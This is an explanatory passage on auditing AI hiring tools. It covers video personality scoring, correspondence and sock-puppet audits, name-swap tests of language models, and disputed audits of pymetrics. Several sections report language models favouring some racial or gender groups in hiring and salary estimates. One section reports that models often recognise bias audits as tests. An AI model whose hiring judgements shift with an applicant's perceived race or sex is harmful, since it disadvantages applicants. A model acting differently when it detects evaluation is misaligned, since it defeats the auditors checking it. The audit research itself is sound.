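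Retorio acknowledges in its instructions to recruiters that perceived personality can differ from actual personality. Its *Personal Interview* suggests follow-up questions to check whether a candidate's "true personality" matches the one the AI perceived. This is sensible advice, but it only helps applicants who reach a personal interview.

Retorio also claims 90% accuracy, meaning that its scores differ by 10% on average from the ratings a group of people would have given. If the group's rating were 3, for example, it might predict 2.7 or 3.3. Software could reach that figure without distinguishing between applicants at all. If observers rate two applicants at 2.7 and two at 3.3, a program that gives everyone a 3 misses each rating by 0.3, or about 10%, and so would be about 90% accurate by this measure.

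The intraclass correlation between Retorio's scores and the human ratings is more informative. It measures agreement and equals 1 when the two match exactly. Retorio reports 0.53 to 0.62, so its software clearly does better than giving everyone the same score. The company calls this moderate agreement "perfect", arguing that a higher figure would mean the AI had copied the assessors' stereotypes. Retorio had adjusted the ratings to remove differences between demographic groups' averages, which would lower agreement somewhat. But ordinary prediction error also lowers it, and one can't tell from the figure alone how much each contributes.

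### How well can such software work?

A fuller test of validity compares the scores with questionnaires and observers' ratings, checks whether the agreement holds for new people and new questions, and measures whether the scores predict job performance. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) covered everything except job performance. The researchers built their own models instead of testing a vendor's, so their results show what the method can achieve, but not how well any commercial product works.

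The researchers collected mock interviews from 1,073 people in three samples, one of online workers and two of students. Each sample answered different questions, and the interviews lasted about three to seven and a half minutes on average. Software extracted what people said, how they sounded and how their faces and heads moved. For each sample, the researchers trained one set of models to predict participants' own questionnaire answers and another to predict the average rating from several people who watched the videos. To test the models on new people, they split each sample into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for every part.

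Scores from the models trained on questionnaires correlated with people's own answers at only about 0.12 on average, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The models trained on observers' ratings reached 0.40, or 16%. The researchers then applied each model to the other two samples, a test that matters commercially because some vendors let employers write their own questions. The average for the observer-trained models fell only slightly, to 0.37, while the questionnaire-trained models averaged below 0.10.

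A fourth sample, of 99 students, took the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. The table gives average correlations for the observer-trained models, next to the agreement between people's own answers and the human observers' ratings.

| Trait | Own answers and observers | Model and observers | Same model, second interview | Different model, second interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
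| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Extraversion did best, probably because it is easy to see and hear. For emotional stability, two models trained on different samples produced almost unrelated rankings of the same people. No trait came near the reliability of 0.90 that Nunnally and Bernstein require for decisions about individuals, although scores changed between interviews partly because people gave different answers the second time.

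In the first column of correlations, people's own answers about conscientiousness correlated with the observers' ratings at only 0.09, so any program that reproduced those ratings perfectly would still predict almost nothing about how conscientious people say they are. Either source could be closer to the truth, since vanity and faking distort self-reports and observers see only a few minutes of behaviour.

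Hickman and colleagues also tested whether the models distinguished between traits. The models trained on the third sample did this poorly when applied to new people. Their scores for different traits resembled each other slightly more than they resembled the observers' ratings of the same trait, which suggests that the models partly measured how good an impression people made overall.

The scores did predict some academic results. In one student sample, extraversion scores correlated with school grades at about 0.2, and conscientiousness scores at 0.11 to 0.21. Beyond what self-reports and observers' ratings explained, the software's scores explained another 2 to 3% of the variation in school grades and 6 to 7% in SAT maths scores, but no significant amount in college grades. Earlier research linked grades mainly to conscientiousness and only weakly to extraversion, so the "extraversion"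 scores may also have captured something else, such as verbal fluency.

### Is agreement with observers enough?

Supporters can point out that the alternative, a human interviewer, is also unreliable. Some of Hickman and colleagues' models, especially those for extraversion, agreed with the average rating at least as well as individual human raters agreed with one another. Hickman and colleagues also cite a study of more than 2,000 people in which human interviews a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35, though a year is much longer than two weeks. In Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Louis Hickman described automated interviews as a potentially "objective, consistent method" that gives more applicants a chance to show their skills than a résumé does.

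Retorio adds that observers' ratings predict job performance better than self-reports. The studies it cites for this used ratings from supervisors, co-workers and customers, who had seen the person at work, whereas Retorio's assessors were strangers watching short clips. The company also cites research closer to its own method, in which judgements from clips of about 30 seconds predicted performance, but it reports no test of whether its software's scores do.

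Such a test is necessary because a measure that correlates with a valid measure is not necessarily valid itself. Suppose a program's scores correlate with observers' ratings at 0.40, and the ratings correlate with job performance at 0.30. If the program's scores predict performance only through what they share with the ratings, their correlation with performance is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.99.

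Critics object mainly to products that vendors sell without such evidence. In the University of Cambridge article *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, the researcher Eleanor Drage said there was "little accountability for how these products are built or tested", and the article named Retorio and myInterview as examples. This criticism is compatible with Hickman's results. A model that researchers have tested on new samples can have modest validity, but that doesn't show that a commercial product is valid.

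Newer studies have extended the method beyond personality but have not settled whether video and voice interview scores measure it. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* examines scores for job competencies, designed to apply across roles and organisations. It attributes the lack of consensus about such tools mainly to a "dearth of published empirical research". Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) examined cognitive ability in *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*

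In *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)*, Cronje (2025) compared 15 trained raters with a program that counted keywords in 161 mock interviews. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.29, and Cronje suggests that AI scoring could replace human raters for general screening. That reading is generous, since the two sets of scores share less than 10% of their variation. But counting words from a fixed dictionary was already a crude technique in 2025, so we can't infer much from the result about what current language models could do.

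### Accents, disabilities and photographs

In all three samples, Hickman's extraversion models gave higher scores to people who said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied their smiles more. Someone who stammers, pauses to find words in a second language or has partial facial paralysis could therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to personality. An accent could also distort scores if the software misrecognises words. MyInterview transcribed Schellmann's German as gibberish and still returned a profile and a match score.

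An auditor could test this as Bayerischer Rundfunk tested glasses, by having people with different accents give the same answers or by editing pauses into a recording. *Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) uses a related method to look for bias by gender, ethnicity and age in personality scores from video interviews. It compares a person's scores with those for a counterfactual version in which one of these attributes differs. Such a comparison can show that an attribute affects the score, but an auditor also needs a separate measure of the person's personality to tell which score is more accurate.

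Photographs contain no speech or movement. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, an online tool built in response to companies that claim to read personality from a face, lets people try face-based scoring. Retorio cites research in which people judged extraversion correctly after seeing a face for 50 milliseconds. Even if software could match that, it might not be relying on the shape of the face. People choose their expression, haircut, clothes and setting, and those choices may reflect personality or just the occasion. An auditor could separate the effects of personality and occasion by scoring several photographs of each person, taken on different days, and comparing the scores with questionnaire results.

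Retorio also used photographs in its own fairness test, running its software on FairFace, a public collection of more than 100,000 faces. It reported that average scores hardly differed between ethnic groups, ages and sexes. For openness, the averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.56. This is some evidence against large gaps between groups, but FairFace has no personality data, so the test could not show whether any individual score was right. The test also used still pictures, whereas applicants submit videos in which they speak.

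### The missing outcomes

To find out whether scores predict job performance, an outsider needs the employer's performance reviews, sales figures or resignation dates, which exist only for people the employer hired.

This usually makes a useful test look worse than it is. Let r be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants. If the employer hires by score alone and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those hired is:

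r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Suppose r is 0.30 and scores follow a bell curve. If the employer hires the top half, u is about 0.60 and the correlation falls to 0.19. If it hires the top tenth, the correlation falls to 0.13. Weaker correlations also take more data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual significance threshold, a researcher needs about 85 people. For 0.19, the researcher needs about 215, which is more than many employers hire for one job.

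The formula can be reversed to estimate r from the people hired, but it fails when employers also use information that the researcher can't see. In a simple example, half of the applicants have high scores and half have low scores, and half of each group has good references. A high score adds 1 point to later performance and good references add 3. Among all applicants, high scorers average 2.5 points and low scorers 1.5. The employer hires everyone with at least one of the two strengths. High scorers still average 2.5, but the only low scorers hired have good references, so they average 3. Among the people hired, the score appears to predict worse performance, although it predicts better performance among all applicants.

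Performance reviews often record a supervisor's impressions. If supervisors and the observers who trained the software share a prejudice, the scores may predict reviews without predicting how well people work. Sales or retention figures are less likely to reflect such a prejudice. Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) describes a study led by the business school Chicago Booth with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. Applicants interviewed by an AI were more likely to turn up for work and to be there after 30 days than those interviewed by people. The partnership gave the researchers data on real outcomes, but they compared AI and human interviewers and did not test whether a personality score predicted who would stay.

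An employer could test a score more directly by collecting it for every applicant, hiding it from the hiring managers and comparing it a year later with the job performance of those hired. There would still be no performance data for rejected applicants, but the score would not have affected who was rejected. An outsider can't run this test without the cooperation of the employer, which would have to pay for the software for a year before using it in hiring decisions.

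## What can auditors learn by inventing applicants?

Auditors who cannot get an employer's records can produce their own data by applying for jobs as invented applicants. Social scientists used this method on human decision-makers long before hiring software was common. In a correspondence study, researchers send matched applications that differ in one attribute, such as the race suggested by a name, and compare the replies. A sock-puppet audit applies the same design to software.

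*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US housing department, who developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers have since applied for jobs and mortgages in the same way. Some hire testers to turn up in person, but two testers always differ in more than their race, and a tester who expects discrimination may help cause it. With written applications, researchers control everything the employer sees.

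### Applying to 108 companies

In a correspondence study, researchers build matched profiles, randomise the attribute of interest, submit the applications and compare outcomes between groups. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 such applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.

Kline and colleagues used software to generate each applicant's history, with a high school near the job, two or three relevant past jobs at local employers and, for half the applicants, an associate degree. They sent the applications in pairs, randomly giving one applicant in each pair a distinctively Black first name and the other a distinctively white one. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name were of that race. A recruiter might have noticed identical résumés, so the two in each pair also differed in other details.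 The software assigned these at random too, so that the two groups were alike on average.

The researchers sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications, a day or two apart. They monitored the invented applicants' phone numbers and email addresses for 30 days. Employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

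The gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. They identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that should wrongly flag no more than about one of them. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who looked only at the pooled results would have found no sex discrimination.

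### How many applications does it take?

Small gaps take very large samples to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true contact rates of two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many applications in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 25% and 23%, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.1771 = 0.3646 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 7,150. For rates of 25% and 15%, n is only about 250. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples n.

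This makes it hard to test a single employer. Kline and colleagues aimed for 1,000 applications per company, or 500 in each group. By the same formula, and ignoring what pairing adds, that is enough to detect a gap of about 7.6 points but not one of 2. To name 23 companies, they first had to estimate how gaps were distributed across all 108 and then judge each company against that distribution. An auditor studying one company's software has no such pool of companies, and thousands of extra applications to one employer would be much easier to notice.

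### From employers to platforms

Correspondence studies usually measure how common discrimination is among many employers. Sandvig and colleagues point out that software auditors more often investigate one particular platform, have to build tools for it, and should expect its owner to resist. They describe five designs for such audits.

| Design | What the researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
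| Code audit | Read the algorithm | Owners keep it secret, and its behaviour also depends on the data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask real users what they saw, or collect their records | No random assignment; people misremember |
| Scraping audit | Send the platform many automated queries | No random assignment; may break the terms of service |
| Sock-puppet audit | Run programs that impersonate users | Feeds the platform false data; legal risk |
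| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as testers | Cost; may still involve false data |

Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, largely because they expected US computer-crime law to make many sock-puppet audits unworkable.

The difference between scraping and experimenting matters in practice. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma and colleagues studied the tools that recruiters use to find candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They collected search results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, covering about 855,000 candidates, and estimated each candidate's gender. Among candidates with similar visible features, men ranked slightly higher in all 12 statistical models, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The effect was largest on CareerBuilder, where a man would rank about 48th if a similar woman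 ranked 50th.

Such a result could arise even if the search engines ignored gender, so Chen and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. These indicated that none of the three engines used a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit input. The gap probably came from some other difference between men's and women's profiles that the statistical models did not account for.

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created pairs of sock-puppet jobseekers on China's four largest job boards, identical except for their declared gender and a matching first name, and recorded which jobs each board recommended. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience, and their advertisements used more stereotypically feminine wording, such as requests for patience. These gaps are precisely estimated but small, and 87.6% of the advertisements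 were the same for both.

Zhang and Kuhn found the gaps in their first measurements, taken before the invented jobseekers had clicked on anything and before any recruiter could have seen them. The boards' software must therefore have been using gender, which Chinese law allows. As the jobseekers applied for recommended jobs over several weeks, the difference in feminine wording grew, which suggests that the software was also responding to the applications and to recruiters' reactions. Because the boards showed their recommendations directly to jobseekers, this audit could separate the software's effects from recruiters' effects more cleanly than most audits can.

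### What a missing reply hides

An applicant to an ordinary employer sees only whether anyone gets in touch, so biased software and biased recruiters can produce the same data. Suppose the software passes half of all applicants, whatever their names, and recruiters then contact 50% of the white-named applicants who reach them and 46% of the Black-named ones. The overall contact rates are 25% and 23%. The rates are the same if the software passes 50% of white-named applicants and 46% of Black-named ones, and recruiters contact half of those who pass in each group. Opposite biases can also cancel out. If the software passes 50% of white-named applicants and 40% of Black-named ones, and recruiters contact 50% and 62.5% of those who remain, the overall contact rate is 25% for both groups.

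The employer may also have filled the job. In Kline's study, 13% of the jobs closed before all eight applications had gone in. Others may have stayed on the website after the employer stopped hiring for them. If that were true of three in ten vacancies, a gap of 3 points among the rest would appear as a gap of 2.1 points overall. Replies also depend on more than how good the applicant looks. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2018) point out that recruiters may not pursue people they expect to turn the job down, which could explain why unemployed applicants often get more calls than employed ones.

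Kline and colleagues looked for the influence of software. Of their 108 companies, 83 used an outside firm to host their application sites, and such firms often advertise automated screening. The racial gap varied little between hosts, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The paper attributes 0.1% of the variation between companies to the host, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point, since its standard deviations of 0.6 points between hosts and 1.85 points between companies give about 10%. That is still a modest share, but it is weak evidence about screening software because employers with the same host can turn on different tools or choose different cut-offs.

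Bommasani and colleagues also searched the same data for applicants whom every employer rejected, another sign of shared software. These applicants were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. In the pymetrics data, where one vendor's models screened everyone, they were more common than independent decisions would produce.

### Tests that invented people cannot take

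The invented applicants could have revealed little about assessments. Where a company required a personality test, Kline and colleagues filled in the answers in advance so that the applicant would pass. They had little choice, because an invented person has no personality to measure, but this meant no test could screen anyone out.

A correspondence study can show that an employer treats two equally good applications differently, but not that a test has an adverse impact. Adverse impact depends on how real members of each group score, and the researchers choose the scores of the applicants they invent.

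Changing an invented applicant's name can't reveal bias in the pymetrics model, because the model scores only how an applicant plays its games. A tester who played twice, under two names, would play differently each time, so the scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the names. A program that played identically both times would get identical scores, and auditors would find no disparity even if the model recommended real Black applicants far less often than real white ones. To test a product like this, auditors need either real players from each group or the vendor's records.

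Some application sites also keep invented people out. Kline and colleagues sampled only companies whose sites suited their method, and had to drop some in later rounds because of new technical barriers. The method would fail entirely with an employer that checks identity documents or holds a live video interview early on. The published results therefore describe companies that are easy to apply to online, and probably leave out those with the most elaborate screening.

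### Who bears the cost?

At the contact rates that Kline and colleagues report, employers phoned, emailed or texted about 20,000 invented applicants. In *Incentivized Resume Rating* (2019), Kessler and colleagues warn that real applicants can also suffer, because employers who learn to recognise researchers' résumés may distrust real people with similar ones.

The people under study have not consented either, and asking them to would spoil the experiment. Sandvig and colleagues report that scholars have generally accepted this because evidence of discrimination is so valuable, but only for important questions. In 2001 a Columbia business professor who wanted to study customer service sent restaurants letters falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

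Audits of software can impose less on people. Zhang and Kuhn studied machine-generated recommendations, and they note that an audit limited to the first round, before anyone applied for a job, would have involved almost no contact with recruiters.

### Asking the language model directly

Some vendors build hiring products on general-purpose language models, and anyone can buy access to many of those models. Auditors can therefore send pairs of résumés that differ only in the name directly to a model, without applying for a job.

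In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

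Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers are informative. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Dividing the difference by all 24,024 pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among employers. Because the model treated both candidates alike in 94% of pairs, about 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect this gap, far fewer than an experiment on employers needs.

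The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the gap through the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the study included only one model from before 2024.

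Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white-sounding names, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

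A null result means little if the test could not have detected a gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in some of the data. Their analysis reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest. Their shortlisting result is barely consistent with the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies, and in Gao's it favoured Black names by about 1 point. If the other four models had no gap, the average over all five would be about 0.2 points in favour of Black names. That is at the edge of Vohra and Ravikiran's 95% interval, which runs from 0.5 points in favour of white names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names.

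Results differ again in studies that measure something other than interview decisions. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary. The male version got the higher average estimate from every model, by 1% to 2.8%, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The versions also differed in wording, with words like "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues gave 300 résumés the same wording in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one playing the expert.

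Keita and colleagues also summarise two studies from 2025 with differing results. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it scored women higher but Black men lower. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps once the prompts contained realistic detail about the job and employer.

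Differences in model age and task explain some of the disagreement. A model could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. The realism of the prompts may matter most. Vohra and Ravikiran used deliberately minimal prompts, while Karvonen and Marks found their large gaps after adding context. A commercial product probably includes plenty of context, so Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring result comes from the less realistic conditions.

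### When the test affects the answer

Language models often recognise these audits. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests to compare identical applications and asked what the requests were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked the candidates as equal every time, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence of concealment. An auditor therefore learns nothing from comparing identical résumés side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran instead based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level. Only 2% of the models' answers described these comparisons as fairness tests.

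The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any name. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places on average. An auditor who always put the white-named applicant first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran came close to a similar mistake. When they reworded their instructions and repeated part of the hiring test, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But in that smaller sample, they had accidentally attached the Black names to weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 points.

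### Why the model is not the product

Even a perfect audit of a language model would not show how a hiring product built on it behaves. The vendor writes its own instructions for the model, may train it further and may combine its output with other scores. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that vendors keep updating these components, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. Vohra and Ravikiran say that their findings do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

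If a product deletes names before the model reads a résumé, a name-swap audit of the model would measure an effect that never occurs in the product. But deleting the name may not hide the applicant's demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models could detect it from the prose of résumés without names.

In some products, the model instead writes a summary of the candidate, which a recruiter or another model reads in place of the résumé. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, changing only the names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, this shift made decisions less stable without consistently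 favouring one group, so an audit that compared only the groups' averages might have missed the effect.

Whether a model satisfies the four-fifths rule also depends on the employer's cut-off. Suppose the model's scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations below another's. If an employer interviews the top half of the higher-scoring group, 42% of the other group will pass, and the impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule. If another employer using the same model interviews only the top 5% of the higher-scoring group, about 3.3% of the other group will pass, and the ratio falls to 0.65, which fails it.

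Auditors can close much of this gap by buying the product as an employer would, as Rhea and colleagues did with Humantic AI and Crystal, and uploading the paired résumés to it. The scores would then reflect the vendor's instructions, its parser and whatever it does with names, and no recruiter would waste time on invented people. The test would still not cover the employer's cut-off or the people who make the final decision.

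### Does changing a name change race?

All these experiments face a philosophical objection. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" is supposed to change only the applicant's race, but names also carry information about class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for language models, acknowledges that the racial signal in names is mixed up with socioeconomic status, and that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. A deeper version of the objection holds that it makes no sense to speak of the same applicant with only the race changed. On this view, being Black in the United States partly consists in how institutions and other people have treated you, which also affects your schooling, neighbourhood and work history.

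The experiment only needs to change what the employer believes about an applicant's race, not the race itself. Under US civil rights law, an employer who contacts fewer applicants because they seem to be Black has treated them unequally, whatever race is and whether or not the applicants exist. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as a manipulation of employers' perceptions. They add that courts would probably reject the excuse that the employer was only using the name to guess at productivity.

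This answers the deeper objection better than it answers the one about class, which is that employers might be reacting to perceived poverty. Kline and colleagues also tested that possibility. Distinctively Black names differ in the typical income and education of the parents who choose them, and so do distinctively white names. If employers were responding to class, contact rates should vary from name to name within each race. The researchers found no significant variation.

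That is useful evidence but not proof. Each first name appeared on roughly 1,100 applications, so the contact rate for any one name has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the racial gap. Testing all the names together is more sensitive but could still miss modest differences.

The reply is harder to apply to language models, because it is less clear what a model infers from a name. Keita and colleagues tested this by asking four models to identify each applicant's racial or ethnic group from 504 résumés, each with several cues besides the name. The models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They identified the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white ones only 8%, usually answering that they could not tell. Vohra and Ravikiran used names alone and did not measure whether the models detected the signal, so weak cues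 may explain part of their null result.

The choice of cue can even reverse an audit's conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A name-swap audit therefore measures a model's response to those names. An auditor should call the result racial bias only if other signals of race, such as dialect or membership of a Black professional society, produce a gap in the same direction.

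## Why did studies of one hiring vendor reach different answers?

Auditors can't test the pymetrics games by changing applicants' names, so they have worked from the company's code and records. Their conclusions seem to conflict. The company's own researchers reported that its models passed applicants from different racial groups at similar rates. The code also passed a university team's audit in 2020. But in 2026, Bommasani and colleagues reported adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions where they could test for it.

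### Who paid, and for what access?

Pymetrics's own analysis covered 60 models that the company built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020, and about 400,000 candidates scored by those models. Pymetrics employees chose the data and wrote the paper. Averaged across models, the impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The analysis had no comparison for Asian candidates.

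*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a cooperative audit in which pymetrics paid a team from Northeastern University and showed them its source code. The contract, which the university has put online, set the fee at $104,465. It gave the company 30 days to check any publication for patentable inventions and proprietary information, but no other power to edit the findings or limit who saw them. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problems and have the auditors describe the fixes. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors, but Wilson and colleagues state that these employees did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

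Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page also provides the budget, the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor, and the final report. The auditors cut one section, on how pymetrics trains its models, because the company considered it proprietary.

Harver, another assessment company, acquired pymetrics in August 2022. The following year pymetrics hired BABL AI for an audit under New York City's law. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reports pooled impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and a verdict of "pass". Pymetrics ran the calculations itself on all the models that employers with a New York presence used in 2022. BABL AI interviewed staff, inspected samples of the data and observed some of the company's procedures.

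Bommasani and colleagues name no funder. Their agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper and let it remove only confidential information. The company had no veto, but it could have cut the research short, because either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. The researchers also can't share the data, so anyone who wants to check their analysis needs new permission from the company.

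| Study | Who paid | Control over publication | What the researchers saw | What they asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own analysis | Pymetrics | Pymetrics | Results for 60 models | How large are the gaps on average? |
| Wilson and colleagues | Pymetrics | 30-day review, no veto | Source code and data for one client | Does the code run the fairness test the company describes? |
| BABL AI | Pymetrics | City law requires a public summary | The company's pooled results and supporting records | Does the company's testing meet the city's requirements? |
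| Bommasani and colleagues | No funder named | 30-day review, no veto | Scores for 4.2 million applications | How large are the gaps in each position, and who fails everywhere? |

### What the code audit tested

Wilson and colleagues checked a test that pymetrics runs before it releases a model. After training the model, a company data scientist runs it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each demographic group. If the lowest group pass rate is less than 80% of the highest, the data scientist has to change the model or abandon it.

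The auditors received eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and the other seven came from work for real clients, but only one of the seven included the data. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They also posed as a dishonest client and supplied manipulated data about current staff, to see whether a biased model could get through. Every attempt failed, because the code either couldn't produce a model that passed the test or corrected for the bad data.

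One weakness was that a data scientist could skip the test and upload a model anyway, since no software check prevented it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors judged this reasonable.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, was the report that the company could show to clients. It concluded that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". That wording is broader than the evidence. The auditors examined how models performed on the bias group before release, and had agreed in advance not to examine the company's annual checks on real applicants or combinations of race and gender. They also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

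### Pooled and separate jobs

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule and roughly agrees with the company's figures.

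Pooling can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 for B |
| Job 2 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 for A |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio shows no disparity. A group B applicant for job 1 gains nothing from group B's advantage in job 2. US guidelines therefore apply the rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors of a vendor with many clients should do the same.

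Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. If the pass rate is 80% for every group at one job and 20% at another, and group A sends 80 of its 100 applications to the easier job while group B sends 20 of its 100, with the rest going to the harder job, the pooled pass rates are 68% and 32%. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although both groups have the same pass rate at each job.

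When Bommasani and colleagues analysed positions separately, 10.6% of those they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% showed it against Asian applicants. The figures for Hispanic and white applicants were below 1%. Because Pymetrics handled far more Asian applicants than Black ones, more Asian applicants were affected. Rates also varied by occupation, with adverse impact against Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 in sales.

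They also report an average ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants across positions, which is easy to mistake for the pooled ratio of 0.90. The ratio for each position compares Black applicants with whichever group did best there. In the two-job example, group B has a ratio of 0.67 in job 1 and 1.0 in job 2, so its average is 0.83 even though its pooled ratio is 1.0.

The company's own analysis is closer to these results than it appears from the average alone. The company calculated a ratio for each model and reported the spread as well as the average, although Bommasani and colleagues describe the analysis as pooling all applications. The ratios for Black candidates averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about a tenth of the models would have fallen below 0.8.

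### How firm are the 82 positions?

A ratio below 0.8 counted only if the gap was also statistically significant. Let s₁ and s₂ be the pass rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the pass rate of the two groups combined. The test statistic is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In job 1 above, p is 0.5, so z = 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.02) = 2.83. Because this exceeds the threshold of 1.96, the job counts as showing adverse impact against group B.

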